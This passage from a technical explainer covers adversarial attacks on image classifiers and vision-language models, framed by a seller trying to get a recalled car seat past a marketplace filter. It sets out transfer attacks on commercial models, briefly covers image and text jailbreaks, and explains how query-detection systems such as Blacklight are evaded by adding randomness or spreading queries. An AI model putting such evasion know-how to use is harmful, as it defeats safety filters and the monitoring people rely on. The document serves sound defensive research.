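Suppose the attacker has a substitute of the same form, and its weights have the same sign as the target's for a share a of the colour values. The edit lowers the target's score wherever the signs agree and raises it wherever they differ. The total drop is

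(2a − 1) × 4.72

If the two models are unrelated, the signs agree for about half of the values (a is about 50%) and the drop is about zero. To overturn the score of +4, the signs must agree for at least 92% of the values. A budget of 16/255 doubles the maximum drop, so 71% agreement is enough. An attacker can therefore compensate for an imperfect substitute with a larger budget.

Real models can agree because they learn from similar photos and come to rely on similar features. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove, for a simplified network, that the smallest successful edit lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as the classifier has categories. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 of 150,528 dimensions. They then use a model with a different architecture and training data to guess which directions matter for the target, and report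 that this makes query attacks more efficient. The proof covers one model at a time, so the evidence that two models share these directions comes from the experiments.

An edit may also exploit a quirk that only the substitute has, much as an overfitted model relies on accidental features of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* by randomly cropping, resizing, rotating or brightening the image during the attack, so that the edit has to work on many versions of the photo. Attackers also often use several substitutes at once, because an edit that fools five different models is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them.

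An attacker could try to build a closer substitute by training it on the target's answers, but this takes many queries. Suya and colleagues mention a method that needs at least 4 million for a model trained on the tiny photos of CIFAR-10. Downloading models that someone else has trained is usually easier.

Transfer was less reliable than querying in the early experiments. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 attack on Clarifai that used several substitutes and no queries to the target, and only 18% of its targeted edits carried over. The attacker's goal also matters. Making a vision-language model misdescribe a photo may be easier than using a photo to make it comply with a request it should refuse. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) discusses earlier work on images designed for the second goal, known as image jailbreaks. These barely transferred to other models, even when researchers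 had optimised them on eight models at once. Text jailbreaks did transfer between models of the same kind, although the success of a single attack ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the target.

Attackers can also combine substitute models with queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses gradients from substitutes to guide a label-only attack, which then needs fewer queries to the target.

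### Gaps and unfair comparisons

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by whether the attacker can query the target, how detailed the target's answers are, how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data, and whether that data is enough to train a useful model.

Many combinations had received little or no attention by 2023. The survey found no attack designed for someone who has plenty of images that only partly resemble the target's training data, although anyone with an internet connection is in that position. The seller could easily collect thousands of photos of car seats, but they wouldn't be the marketplace's photos. The survey also found only one attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, designed for a target that reveals its top few scores, even though many commercial services work that way.

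Suya and colleagues tested whether this gap was easy to close by adapting Square Attack, a strong attack that uses all the scores, to use only the top score. The adapted version clearly beat the 2018 attack as the number of queries grew, but it mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. An attacker who sees the top score can always ignore it and run SignFlip, so the weak results for this setting were due more to the attacks used than to the robustness of the targets.

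Some published comparisons were also unfair. The paper that introduced the ODS-RGF attack gave it four substitute models but compared it with Square Attack, which had none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models in the simplest way they could, by running a transfer attack first and then using Square Attack only on the photos where the transfer had failed.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
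|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no substitutes | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four substitutes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

Much of the apparent advantage of ODS-RGF therefore came from the substitutes. In the same experiment, substitutes cut the average number of queries by about 95%.

Researchers usually compared transfer attacks after a fixed number of rounds, often 10 or 40. This was a problem because some attacks take much longer per round than others, and an attacker can keep going past the limit. One attack's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer, and it still took less time than a slower attack needed for 40 rounds.

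An attacker who can't query the target also has trouble knowing when to stop, because they can't see whether more rounds help. Edits fooled the substitutes almost every time after very few rounds, while success on the target kept rising for much longer. Against one defended target, however, success peaked after about ten rounds and then fell.

### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their main vision-language models, so researchers use these models to test whether edits transfer without white-box access. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that edits carry over less well to commercial models than to open ones, because commercial models differ more from the available substitutes. It therefore combines several substitutes with varied inputs in its commercial tests. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal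 Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical strong set-up, in which the attack uses five image models as substitutes and runs for 50 rounds with a budget of 16/255. The target then describes each of 100 edited photos.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports the highest recent success rates, with 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its attack, M-Attack-V2, also works within an ℓ∞ budget. Earlier attacks reached at most 45% on the two OpenAI models, but 85–87% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

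These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. On the strictest of the paper's three keyword-matching scores, the attack reached only 0.48 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, about half its headline rate. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 68% instead of 60% in a separate test of the attack's components, so differences of a few points probably mean little. In a study, the edits looked about as conspicuous to human viewers as those of the previous version of the attack, which doesn't establish that viewers would miss them.

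*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) attacks older models, using a single open model, ALBEF, as the substitute and asking the targets for captions. An attack succeeds if CLIP rates the match between image and caption below a threshold. The success rate was 67.71% on Claude 3.5 and 67.46% on GPT-4o, up from 52.71% and 58.70% for a comparison attack. A vague caption might also fall below the threshold, so some of these successes may not be misreadings.

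In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), the attacker edits both an image and its caption, again with ALBEF as the substitute, and the target decides whether the two match. An existing attack called SGA succeeded on 69.0% of pairs with GPT-4.1 Nano and 68.6% with GPT-4.1 Mini. It succeeded less often with the newer models, on 32.9% of pairs with GPT-5 Nano and 47.4% with GPT-5 Mini. Because the attacker also changes the caption, these rates don't isolate the effect of the edited photo.

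Transfer to commercial models clearly works much of the time, often with budgets that are large by white-box standards. It is harder to say how often it would work on the marketplace's filter, because the commercial models tested all describe photos or compare them with text. The filter performs one narrow task, and a company might have trained it on thousands of pictures of that particular seat.

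### Query limits and stateful detection

A target's operator can make querying harder by returning less information. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, note that rounding the scores or adding noise is an easy defence against score-based attacks. The attacker can still use a label-only attack. Operators can also charge for each query or limit the number per account, which matters most for attacks that need thousands of queries.

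Stateful detection keeps a record of past queries and looks for long runs of slight variations on the same photo. Query attacks usually produce such runs, though any single query can pass for an ordinary photo. When the detector finds a run, the operator can block the account or investigate.

An early detector compared queries only within each account, so an attacker could avoid it by spreading queries over many accounts. Blacklight, a later detector, compares each photo with a shared record of everyone's queries, so using more accounts doesn't help. It stores short fingerprints taken from parts of each image and flags a new image if too many of its fingerprints match earlier ones.

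Attackers can also mix their queries with harmless ones. Lee and colleagues tested this by placing the first 50 queries of an attack among 7,000 harmless images, including 2,000 stills from video cameras, which naturally look alike. On ImageNet, Blacklight with its standard settings caught 91% of the attack queries on average, but its false-alarm rate was 42%.

When their own detector finds a group of similar images, it also tests whether the classifier's scores drift over time, as they tend to when someone chooses each query based on the last answer. Scores for camera stills mostly don't drift like this. The marketplace could run this check even if sellers never saw a score, because it has the scores. The detector caught all the attack queries, to two decimal places, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. That is a large improvement, but 6% of 7,000 harmless images is still 420 false alarms for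 50 attack queries. On a marketplace where nearly all sellers are honest, almost every alarm would be false.

The detector may also recognise some attacks only after they have succeeded. On ImageNet, it needed 45 queries on average to identify an attack, while Liu, Zhang and colleagues needed a median of 39 to complete one on ResNet-50. These figures don't come from a direct comparison, because Lee and colleagues tested mostly older attacks.

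Attackers can also make their queries less alike. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested their attack against Blacklight with a limit of 100 queries. Blacklight detected the basic version in about 77% of cases and six earlier attacks in 95–100%. When they added some random variation to the queries, Blacklight detected the attack in no cases, and it succeeded on 41–43% of photos. Lee and colleagues also found a weakness in Blacklight, and report that their own detector withstands an attack designed to adapt to such defences.

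None of this stops a pure transfer attack, because the attacker submits only the finished edit, leaving no series of similar queries to detect.

### The seller's position

The seller gets a label-only answer, accept or reject, and has to create a listing and wait for a decision to make each query. Each rejection also leaves a record of someone trying to sell a recalled seat. On ResNet-50, the median attack by Liu, Zhang and colleagues would have required 39 listings of nearly the same photo. The marketplace could interrupt this without a sophisticated detector, for instance by suspending accounts after five rejections for the same recalled product. Honest sellers would rarely reach that limit. A seller could get around it by using many accounts, but would need several more accounts to sell one seat.

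The seller does have one advantage over the attackers in these experiments. Label-only attacks use many of their queries to shrink an edit that already works until it fits the perturbation budget. The seller has no such budget and can stop at the first accepted photo that still shows the seat.

A substitute would also let the seller do most of the work offline. The seller could download several image models, prepare a few different edits that fool all of them, and upload these one at a time. If each edit had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of five would work about 83% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because edits made on the same substitutes tend to fail for the same reasons.

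## What a perturbation budget measures

The seller has no perturbation budget (ε), but nearly all the success rates in the experiments above depend on one. Researchers use the budget for three purposes.

The budget ε can be a proxy for what people notice. A researcher may choose 8/255 because viewers supposedly can't tell the edited photo from the original at that size, which could be tested by showing photos to people. The budget can also be a limit on the attacker. The marketplace would impose such a limit if it compared every upload with the manufacturer's catalogue picture and refused any photo that differed by more than 8 steps in any colour value. Checking what the upload page accepts would show whether such a limit exists. Finally, ε can be the range over which a defender claims robustness. An attack within that range can refute the claim, and a proof can sometimes establish it.

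Arguments often shift from one use of a perturbation budget to another. One such argument is that people can't see changes below 8/255, so attackers will keep their edits below 8/255, so a filter that withstands 8/255 is secure. These are separate claims about human eyesight, the attacker's behaviour and the filter, and each needs its own evidence. The second claim fails if attackers don't mind being seen, or if larger edits also go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues found that papers on defences often take a norm meant as a proxy for perception and treat it as a constraint on the attacker.

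### Three edits to one photo

The table shows three edits to a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1.

| Edit | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 100% |
| Move a 20×20 square by 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 0.8% |
| Shift one-pixel black and white stripes by one pixel | 1 | 388 | 100% |

The faint pattern changes each of the image's 150,528 values by 8/255, so its ℓ2 norm is 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. The square covers 400 pixels with three color values each, and changing all 1,200 values by 0.5 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 × √1,200, or about 17.3. The square is easy to see, for instance as a pale patch on a dark wall, yet its norm is only 1.4 times that of the faint pattern. An ℓ2 budget of 12.2 would also let an attacker turn a 7×7 block of pixels from black to white.

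The stripes fill the whole photo. Shifting them by one pixel swaps the black and white columns, so all 150,528 values change by 1, but a viewer would still see the same stripes. The ℓ2 norm of this change is 388, the largest possible for a photo of this size and equal to the distance between an all-black photo and an all-white one.

The effect is similar but less extreme in ordinary photos. If a dark seat with a value of 40 stands against a pale wall with a value of 220, shifting the photo by one pixel changes some values along the seat's outline by 180 steps, more than 22 times a budget of 8/255. Jordan and colleagues make the same point about small rotations, which can also fool classifiers.

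### Small norms and visible changes

The stripes show that two pictures can look alike without a small norm between them, and a small norm doesn't guarantee that they look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges or corners can change what people see while keeping the norm small, and argues that no single norm covers every aspect of human similarity judgements.

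Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a figure by Wang and Bovik in which several versions of one image are the same ℓ2 distance from the original but look very different from one another. Whatever distance the budget allows, some images at that distance are obviously different from the original, while others take a viewer a long time to tell apart from it. Gilmer and colleagues add that whether viewers notice a difference also depends on how much time and motivation they have to look for it.

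In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether a small norm is enough to keep an image's meaning intact. They asked 399 people to name the digit or object in each image, choosing from ten options. Some participants saw unedited images, others saw adversarial examples designed to fool only a classifier, and a third group saw edits of about the same norm designed to mislead people as well.

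For the ℓ0 test, a member of the team altered handwritten digits in a photo editor, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average. For the other two tests, an algorithm edited tiny colour photos from CIFAR-10, either preserving or destroying the picture's structure within the same budget. The table shows how often people gave the right answer.

| Budget | Unedited | Designed to fool a classifier | Designed to fool people too |
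|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These budgets were larger than they may sound. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 is about 25 colour steps, roughly three times 8/255. An ℓ2 norm of 6, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photo, changes each value by about 28 steps. The same change per value on a 224-pixel photo would have an ℓ2 norm of 42, so an ℓ2 budget is hard to interpret without the image size. The experiment by Sharif and colleagues shows that limiting the norm didn't by itself keep the changes invisible. They accept that people might be impossible to fool at lower budgets, and they don't claim that earlier adversarial examples were visible.

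There is some evidence of the same problem at 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a fair number of the edits that fooled a classifier within this budget also changed which object people saw. The classifier combines several resolutions of each image. Benchmarks count these edits as classifier errors, on the assumption that no edit within 8/255 changes the correct answer. If the object does look different, the classifier may not have made a mistake. This is an observation from examining the note's own attacks, so it is weaker evidence than the controlled studies by Sharif and colleagues.

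### What viewers notice

A viewer may recognise the car seat and still see that someone has edited the photo. Studies of whether viewers notice such edits have produced quite different results, partly because the viewers' tasks differed.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* showed viewers 25 edited and 25 clean images in random order and asked them to label each one. They flagged 42% of the edited images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They also flagged more of the clean images at the lower budget, so some of the 27.4% were probably guesses.

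In a second test, ten people saw 40 images, each edited by one of four attacks at 16/255. The researchers falsely told them that exactly half were edited and asked them to pick those 20. Random choice would select 50% of each attack's images on average. The participants selected 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of the other two. The attacks thus differed greatly in visibility despite having the same ℓ∞ budget. The percentages measure only relative visibility, because participants had to choose 20 images whether or not they noticed any edits.

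*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) studied edits that people might add to their own face photos to stop others from training an image generator on them. Its user study used 30 pairs of original and edited photos for each budget. Viewers did no better than chance at 4/255, where the Z-score was −0.39. The score rose to 0.28 at 8/255 and 1.23 at 16/255, still below 1.64, the usual threshold for a one-sided test. The results therefore don't reliably show that viewers could detect the edits at any budget, but they also don't rule out that viewers sometimes saw the smaller ones.

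Edits confined to a small area can also go unnoticed. *IAP* (2025) tested patches on 28 people with a machine-learning background, most of whom already knew about adversarial examples. Each person saw ten pairs of images for IAP and ten for another method, MPGD, and said whether the left image, the right, both or neither was adversarial. They correctly identified IAP's patches 4.2% of the time and MPGD's 94.5% of the time.

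Judging one photo alone is harder than comparing two versions side by side, and closer to a buyer's position. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for having people judge single photos. Participants rate on a scale how modified each image looks, and random assignment means they may never see the original of an edited image. Attention checks exclude people who click without looking.

Survey instructions can also affect whether people notice a perturbation. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) began its survey by showing participants a clean image and one edited at 8/255, which it described as highly perturbed. People who have just seen what the noise looks like may notice it more often than a buyer who is checking whether the straps are worn. A single budget for the whole photo also doesn't reflect that the buyer may look more closely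 at the seat than at the floor.

### LPIPS and SSIM

Researchers can't run a user study for every step of an attack, so they often estimate visibility with a formula. Two common choices are the structural similarity index (SSIM) and learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS).

SSIM compares two images in small windows. It measures whether each pair of windows has similar average brightness, similar contrast, and light and dark areas in the same places. For windows x and y, the standard formula is

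SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

where μ is a window's average value, σ² is its variance and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows. The constants c₁ and c₂ are small numbers that prevent division by zero, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. The final score is the average over all windows, and 1 means that the images are identical.

Suppose the photo shows a plain grey wall with every value at 0.5. Raising every value by 8/255 gives an SSIM of about 0.998. If an attacker instead raises half of the pixels and lowers the other half by the same amount in a fine checkerboard, the SSIM is only about 0.48, because this edit adds texture to the wall. Both edits have an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of 12.2.

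The shifted stripes show a weakness of SSIM. Dark and light swap places within every window, so the covariance is negative and the score is close to −1, the lowest possible, even though the picture looks the same. Sharif and colleagues found similar failures with real images. A slight rotation or shift of a horse photo gave an SSIM of 0.36. Two images of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 between one of those images and a noisy copy of it.

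LPIPS compares two images by the activations they produce inside a neural network trained to classify images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains the calculation. At each position in each layer, LPIPS scales each image's vector of activations to length 1. It then compares the two vectors, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. The differences at all positions and layers add up to a single distance, where 0 means no measured difference.

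Suppose a position has only two activations, 3 and 4 in the original photo and 4 and 3 in the edited version. Scaling turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), with a squared difference of 0.08 before weighting. If the edit had instead doubled the activations to 6 and 8, scaling would have given (0.6, 0.8) again, a difference of zero. LPIPS is therefore more sensitive to changes in the mix of features than to changes in their overall strength.

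Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, used both measures on attacks that change a model's confidence without changing its answer. They compared these attacks with two harmless operations: saving a photo as a high-quality JPEG, and cropping it by two pixels and then resizing it.

| Change | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
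| JPEG copy at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack changed the images about eleven times as much as JPEG compression did, and slightly less than the crop did, as measured by LPIPS. It also falls between the two on SSIM, but much further from the crop, probably because cropping and resizing shifts fine detail slightly. This comparison gives a sense of scale but doesn't show that the attack is as hard to notice as a small crop. These figures are also averages, and individual images varied widely, with LPIPS as high as 0.385 in one case. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that a minority of the edits are visible on close inspection, and they don't claim that the attack is invisible.

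Results at the same budget vary between datasets. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has a mean LPIPS of 0.09 and a mean SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255. These become 0.24 and 0.63 at 16/255, and 0.40 and 0.47 at 32/255. The paper uses these figures to measure distortion and does not claim that they show the edits are imperceptible.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* proposes setting the budget in LPIPS instead of a norm, and *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) develops proofs of robustness for such budgets. But LPIPS depends on a neural network, which an attacker can also fool. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructed pairs of images that look different to people but have a small LPIPS distance, as well as barely visible edits that greatly increase the distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reversed a metric's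 ranking of which of two images is closer to a reference, using imperceptible edits that left people's ranking unchanged.

Combining several measures doesn't automatically help either. Requiring an edit to pass both an ℓ∞ test and an SSIM test still excludes the shifted stripes. If passing either test is enough, the rule allows any visible edit that passes one of them. Sharif and colleagues recommend testing with people as well as with formulas.

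### The case for norm budgets

Carlini and colleagues' main argument is about testing, and it doesn't require norms to match human vision. Once a defender fixes a distance measure D and a budget ε, anyone can check whether an edited version x′ of a photo x satisfies D(x, x′) ≤ ε and whether the classifier gets it wrong. "Withstands edits that people won't notice" is much harder to test, because critics and defenders can disagree about who is looking and for how long. D need not be a norm, and Carlini and colleagues note that a suitable choice depends on the task. In malware detection, the size of a change may not matter at all, so long as the program still works.

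They also expect a model's failures within a budget to carry over to realistic attacks, but they don't expect the same of its successes. Suppose the marketplace's filter still recognises 60 of 100 seat photos under the worst edits within 4/255. An attacker with the same knowledge of the filter who can also shift the photo or change the lighting can still make those small edits, and so can get at least 40 photos accepted. If the filter recognised 95 photos within the budget, the same attacker could get at least five accepted, and possibly all 100.

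Jordan and colleagues found that classifiers trained on adversarial examples made by adding noise remained vulnerable to small geometric changes, and that those trained on geometric changes remained vulnerable to added noise. Combining the two types of edit caused far more errors than either did alone at a similar measured distortion.

The first half holds only if small changes do not alter the correct answer, which Carlini and colleagues state as an assumption behind the standard definition. An edit within the budget that also made the seat unrecognisable to buyers would count as a failure in the test but be useless to the seller. This is probably rare at 4/255 on a large photo, but the results of Sharif and colleagues make it a more serious concern for large budgets on tiny images.

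### What a certificate promises

Robust accuracy measures how well a classifier did against the attacks researchers tried. A certificate is a proof that covers every edit within a given radius, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet.

The toy classifier from the section on white-box attackers has weights of ±0.001 and gives the seller's photo a score of +4. An edit with an ℓ2 norm of 1 can change that score by at most 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.388. Since 4 / 0.388 is about 10.3, no edit with an ℓ2 norm below 10.3 can change the classifier's answer.

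The faint pattern has a norm of 12.2, which is outside this radius, and with the right signs it fools the classifier. The 20×20 square has a larger norm of 17.3, but it can lower the score by only 1,200 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.6, so the classifier's answer stays the same. A certificate covers only edits within its radius, so an edit outside it may or may not fool the classifier.

For a real network, the equivalent of 0.388 is the Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the scores can change for each unit of change in the photo. The margin q(x) is the difference between the highest score and the runner-up. In the ℓ2 norm, the answer can't change as long as

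‖δ‖₂ < q(x) / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 accounts for an edit that lowers the leading score while raising another. If the seat photo has a margin of 3 and L is 2, the certified radius is about 1.06.

For standard networks, the available upper bounds on L are too loose to be useful. Researchers can build special networks with a small L, but these are usually somewhat less accurate. They can also classify hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of each photo and take the most common label, which is slow.

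*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that leaves the classifier unchanged and is designed to guarantee the rejection of every edit within the budget that would change the classifier's answer. It relies on the fact that a small edit can push a photo only slightly into another category. If an edit δ changes the answer, the margin of the edited photo is at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂ − q(x). With L = 2, an original margin q(x) of 3 and a budget of 1.5, the wrong category can lead by no more than about 1.24.

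But the marketplace wouldn't know the original photo's margin. To be sure of catching every such edit, it would have to allow for an original margin of zero and reject any photo with a margin of up to 4.24. It would then also reject the unedited seat photo and honest sellers' photos with similar margins. To reduce false alarms, the practical detectors slightly alter the photo they receive, use the result in place of the missing original, and estimate L from how the scores change.

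Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection. A valid limit on L guarantees that the detector rejects every successful edit within the budget, while an estimate guarantees this only for edits where the estimate is high enough. The detector may also reject other edits without a guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a standard network, it rejected every successful edit they tested within the budget, but the proof covered only 62–82% of them. Checking whether the proof applies requires the original photo, which researchers have but the marketplace doesn't, so an operator couldn't tell which rejections were guaranteed.

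False alarms depend heavily on the budget and the classifier. On ImageNet with a ViT-B/16 model and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the detector caught all the edits tested and rejected 3.6% of clean photos. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16 and a budget of 0.5, one version of the detector rejected 93.6% of clean photos. Adversarial training of the classifier cut this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. A detector that rejected every photo would also meet the definition of certified detection, so the guarantee has to be reported with the false-alarm rate.

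These radii are also small. On a 224-pixel photo with values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 lets an attacker change about 650 of the 150,528 colour values by one step each, or one value by 25 steps. The faint pattern at 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm 122 times this budget.

The paper lists the ℓ2 limit among the attacker's capabilities, but also says that the defender chooses the budget and that it is "announced as a deployment-side protection level". The budget is therefore a claim about the defence, and nothing stops an attacker from exceeding it. Zhang and colleagues explicitly claim nothing about attackers who do. Yet one of their motivating examples is someone who alters a banned image just enough to pass a platform's filter while keeping it recognisable, and an image can stay recognisable after an edit with an ℓ2 norm above 0.1. If the seller repainted the wall behind the seat and this changed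 half of the photo's values by 0.3, the edit would have an ℓ2 norm of about 82 and leave every pixel of the seat unchanged.

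## Edits confined to the background

A background-only edit, such as recoloring the wall behind a car seat in a photo, leaves the subject unchanged. People identify an object mostly by looking at it, but a classifier's output can depend on any pixel in the photo.

### A budget of zero on the subject

A mask is a map, as large as the photo, that marks which pixels the attacker may edit. Let mᵢ be 1 if colour value i belongs to the background and 0 if it belongs to the subject. A background-only attack with an ℓ∞ budget is then the standard problem with one condition changed:

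maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε · mᵢ for every i

Background pixels have the same perturbation limit as before, but the limit for the subject's pixels is zero, so they cannot change. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (Rothberg, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of attack, setting ε to zero for every pixel inside a box around the object.

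PGD needs only a small adjustment. After each step, the attack clips every value to its own budget, which is zero for the subject, so the subject's values return to the original. Suppose a red value is 200 on the wall and 90 on the seat's cover. After three steps of 2, the wall's value may have reached 206, while the cover's value is still 90. The classifier processes the whole photo at every step, so the gradient for the wall also depends on the unedited seat.

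An attacker could also run PGD on the whole photo and then restore the subject's original pixels. For the toy classifier this would make no difference, because each value contributes to the score separately. In a real network the attack is usually weaker, because PGD optimized the background changes together with changes to the subject that have since been removed. The training algorithm of Rothberg and colleagues works this way, so its edits may be weaker than those from an attack restricted to the background from the start.

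Other attacks replace the background instead of adding to it. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, compute the edited photo as

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies two lists value by value. Where m is 0, the photo keeps its original value. Where m is 1, it takes the value in δ, whatever was there before. This version has no ε, so the attacker may use any valid colour within the mask.

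### Where the subject ends

The choice of mask for a real photo can change the result of a test. The simplest mask is a bounding box, a rectangle around the subject. A car seat isn't rectangular, so its box also contains bits of wall beside the headrest. The attacker can't edit these pixels even though they are background, so the test slightly underestimates the attacker. If the box is too tight, the seat's handle may stick out, and the attacker can edit part of the subject. Rothberg and colleagues got their boxes from another neural network and acknowledge that a few of the pixels they changed didn't belong to the background.

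A mask that follows the exact outline avoids most of this, but a single pixel at the edge often mixes the colours of the seat and the wall. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) confines its edits to the foreground and widens its mask to include the boundary. Someone who wants to keep the subject intact can widen the protected area in the same way. Widening it by only a few pixels may not be enough if the system shrinks the photo. When a photo goes from 1,120 to 224 pixels across, each new pixel combines about 25 old ones, so an edit right next to the seat can end up inside the seat's outline in the smaller copy.

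The seat's shadow is harder to assign to either the seat or the background. It falls on floor pixels, but the seat casts it, and a viewer can infer something about the seat's shape and position from it. A researcher testing whether a classifier relies on irrelevant surroundings should protect the shadow from edits, since it is relevant. If a marketplace is testing what a seller could get away with, it should allow edits that erase the shadow, because the seller could make them too.

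*Attacking Object Detectors via Imperceptible Patches on Background* (Li, Bian and Lyu, 2019) gives the example of a person crossing the street with luggage, where an edit to the luggage could stop a detector from finding the person. The luggage counts as background only if the system doesn't have to detect it too, so the same photo needs different masks for different tasks.

The background sometimes helps determine the correct answer. Suppose the manufacturer recalled only the 2023 version of the seat, and the 2024 version looks identical apart from the date on its cardboard packaging. The seller photographs a 2023 seat in front of its box and edits the date in the photo to 2024. No pixel of the seat has changed, but the photo now appears to show a legal seat, and a careful human would accept it too. This is more a forgery than a classifier error, and a test that counted it as an error would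 penalize the classifier for reading the date correctly. A background-only edit is certain to preserve the correct answer only if that answer depends on the subject alone. That is usually true when the question is which animal a photo shows, but not when it is whether a seat is properly fitted in a car.

### The subset argument

A whole-image attack may change any pixel, so its options include every background-only edit within the same budget ε. The best background-only attack therefore can't beat the best whole-image attack at that budget, whether the budget is measured in the ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. For the same reason, a certificate covering every edit of up to ε also covers the background-only ones, and true robust accuracy is at least as high under background-only edits as under whole-image edits.

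The toy classifier from the section on white-box attackers shows how much the restriction can cost. Editing the whole photo at 8/255 lowered its score by 4.72, enough to turn +4 negative. If half of the 150,528 colour values are background, the most that a background-only edit can achieve is

75,264 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 2.36

An edit confined to the background that lowers the classifier's score from +4.00 to +1.64 leaves its answer correct. With a budget of 20/255, the score drops by 5.90 to −1.90 and the edit succeeds. The smaller the background, the larger the budget the attacker needs. An attacker who can edit the whole photo needs about 7/255, compared with 14/255 when half of the photo is background and 34/255 when only a fifth is.

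The choice of mask can also decide whether the attack succeeds. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, an exact outline that leaves half the photo editable allows a large enough drop (4.72), but a bounding box that leaves only 40% editable does not (3.78).

The subset argument doesn't apply when comparing a 20/255 edit to the background with an 8/255 edit to the whole image, because neither set of edits contains the other. Anyone who claims that background-only edits widen the threat has to explain why the two kinds of edit shouldn't be compared at an equal ε, and there are a few good reasons why they shouldn't.

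An attacker may edit only the background because they can't alter the subject. A vandal, for example, might be able to put up a poster behind a stop sign but not reach the sign. If a marketplace made sellers paste the manufacturer's catalogue picture of a seat onto their own backdrop, sellers could still change the pixels around the seat. A defender who assumed that a fixed subject makes a photo safe would overlook attacks that use the background.

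Checks that cover only the subject of a photo also miss edits to the background. Suppose the marketplace's software crops the photo to the seat, compares it with a reference picture and flags signs of tampering. An edit to the whole image might fail this comparison, but an edit confined to the background would pass, however large it was.

Larger changes may also go unnoticed in the background. Coloured speckles on the seat's fabric could make a buyer suspect mould, but the same speckles on a carpet may look like part of the carpet, which is why the two areas have separate budgets. If the seller had the filter's weights, could edit the whole photo and faced the same limit everywhere, leaving the seat alone would only weaken the attack.

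### Why models use backgrounds

Training reinforces a classifier's use of any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns in the background. If most training photos of fish show water, the classifier lowers its loss by raising the score for "fish" whenever a photo contains water. This also improves its accuracy on new photos, as long as fish keep appearing in water.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how strong such patterns are. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Models trained only on backgrounds, with the object blacked out or covered, classified around 40–50% of test photos correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

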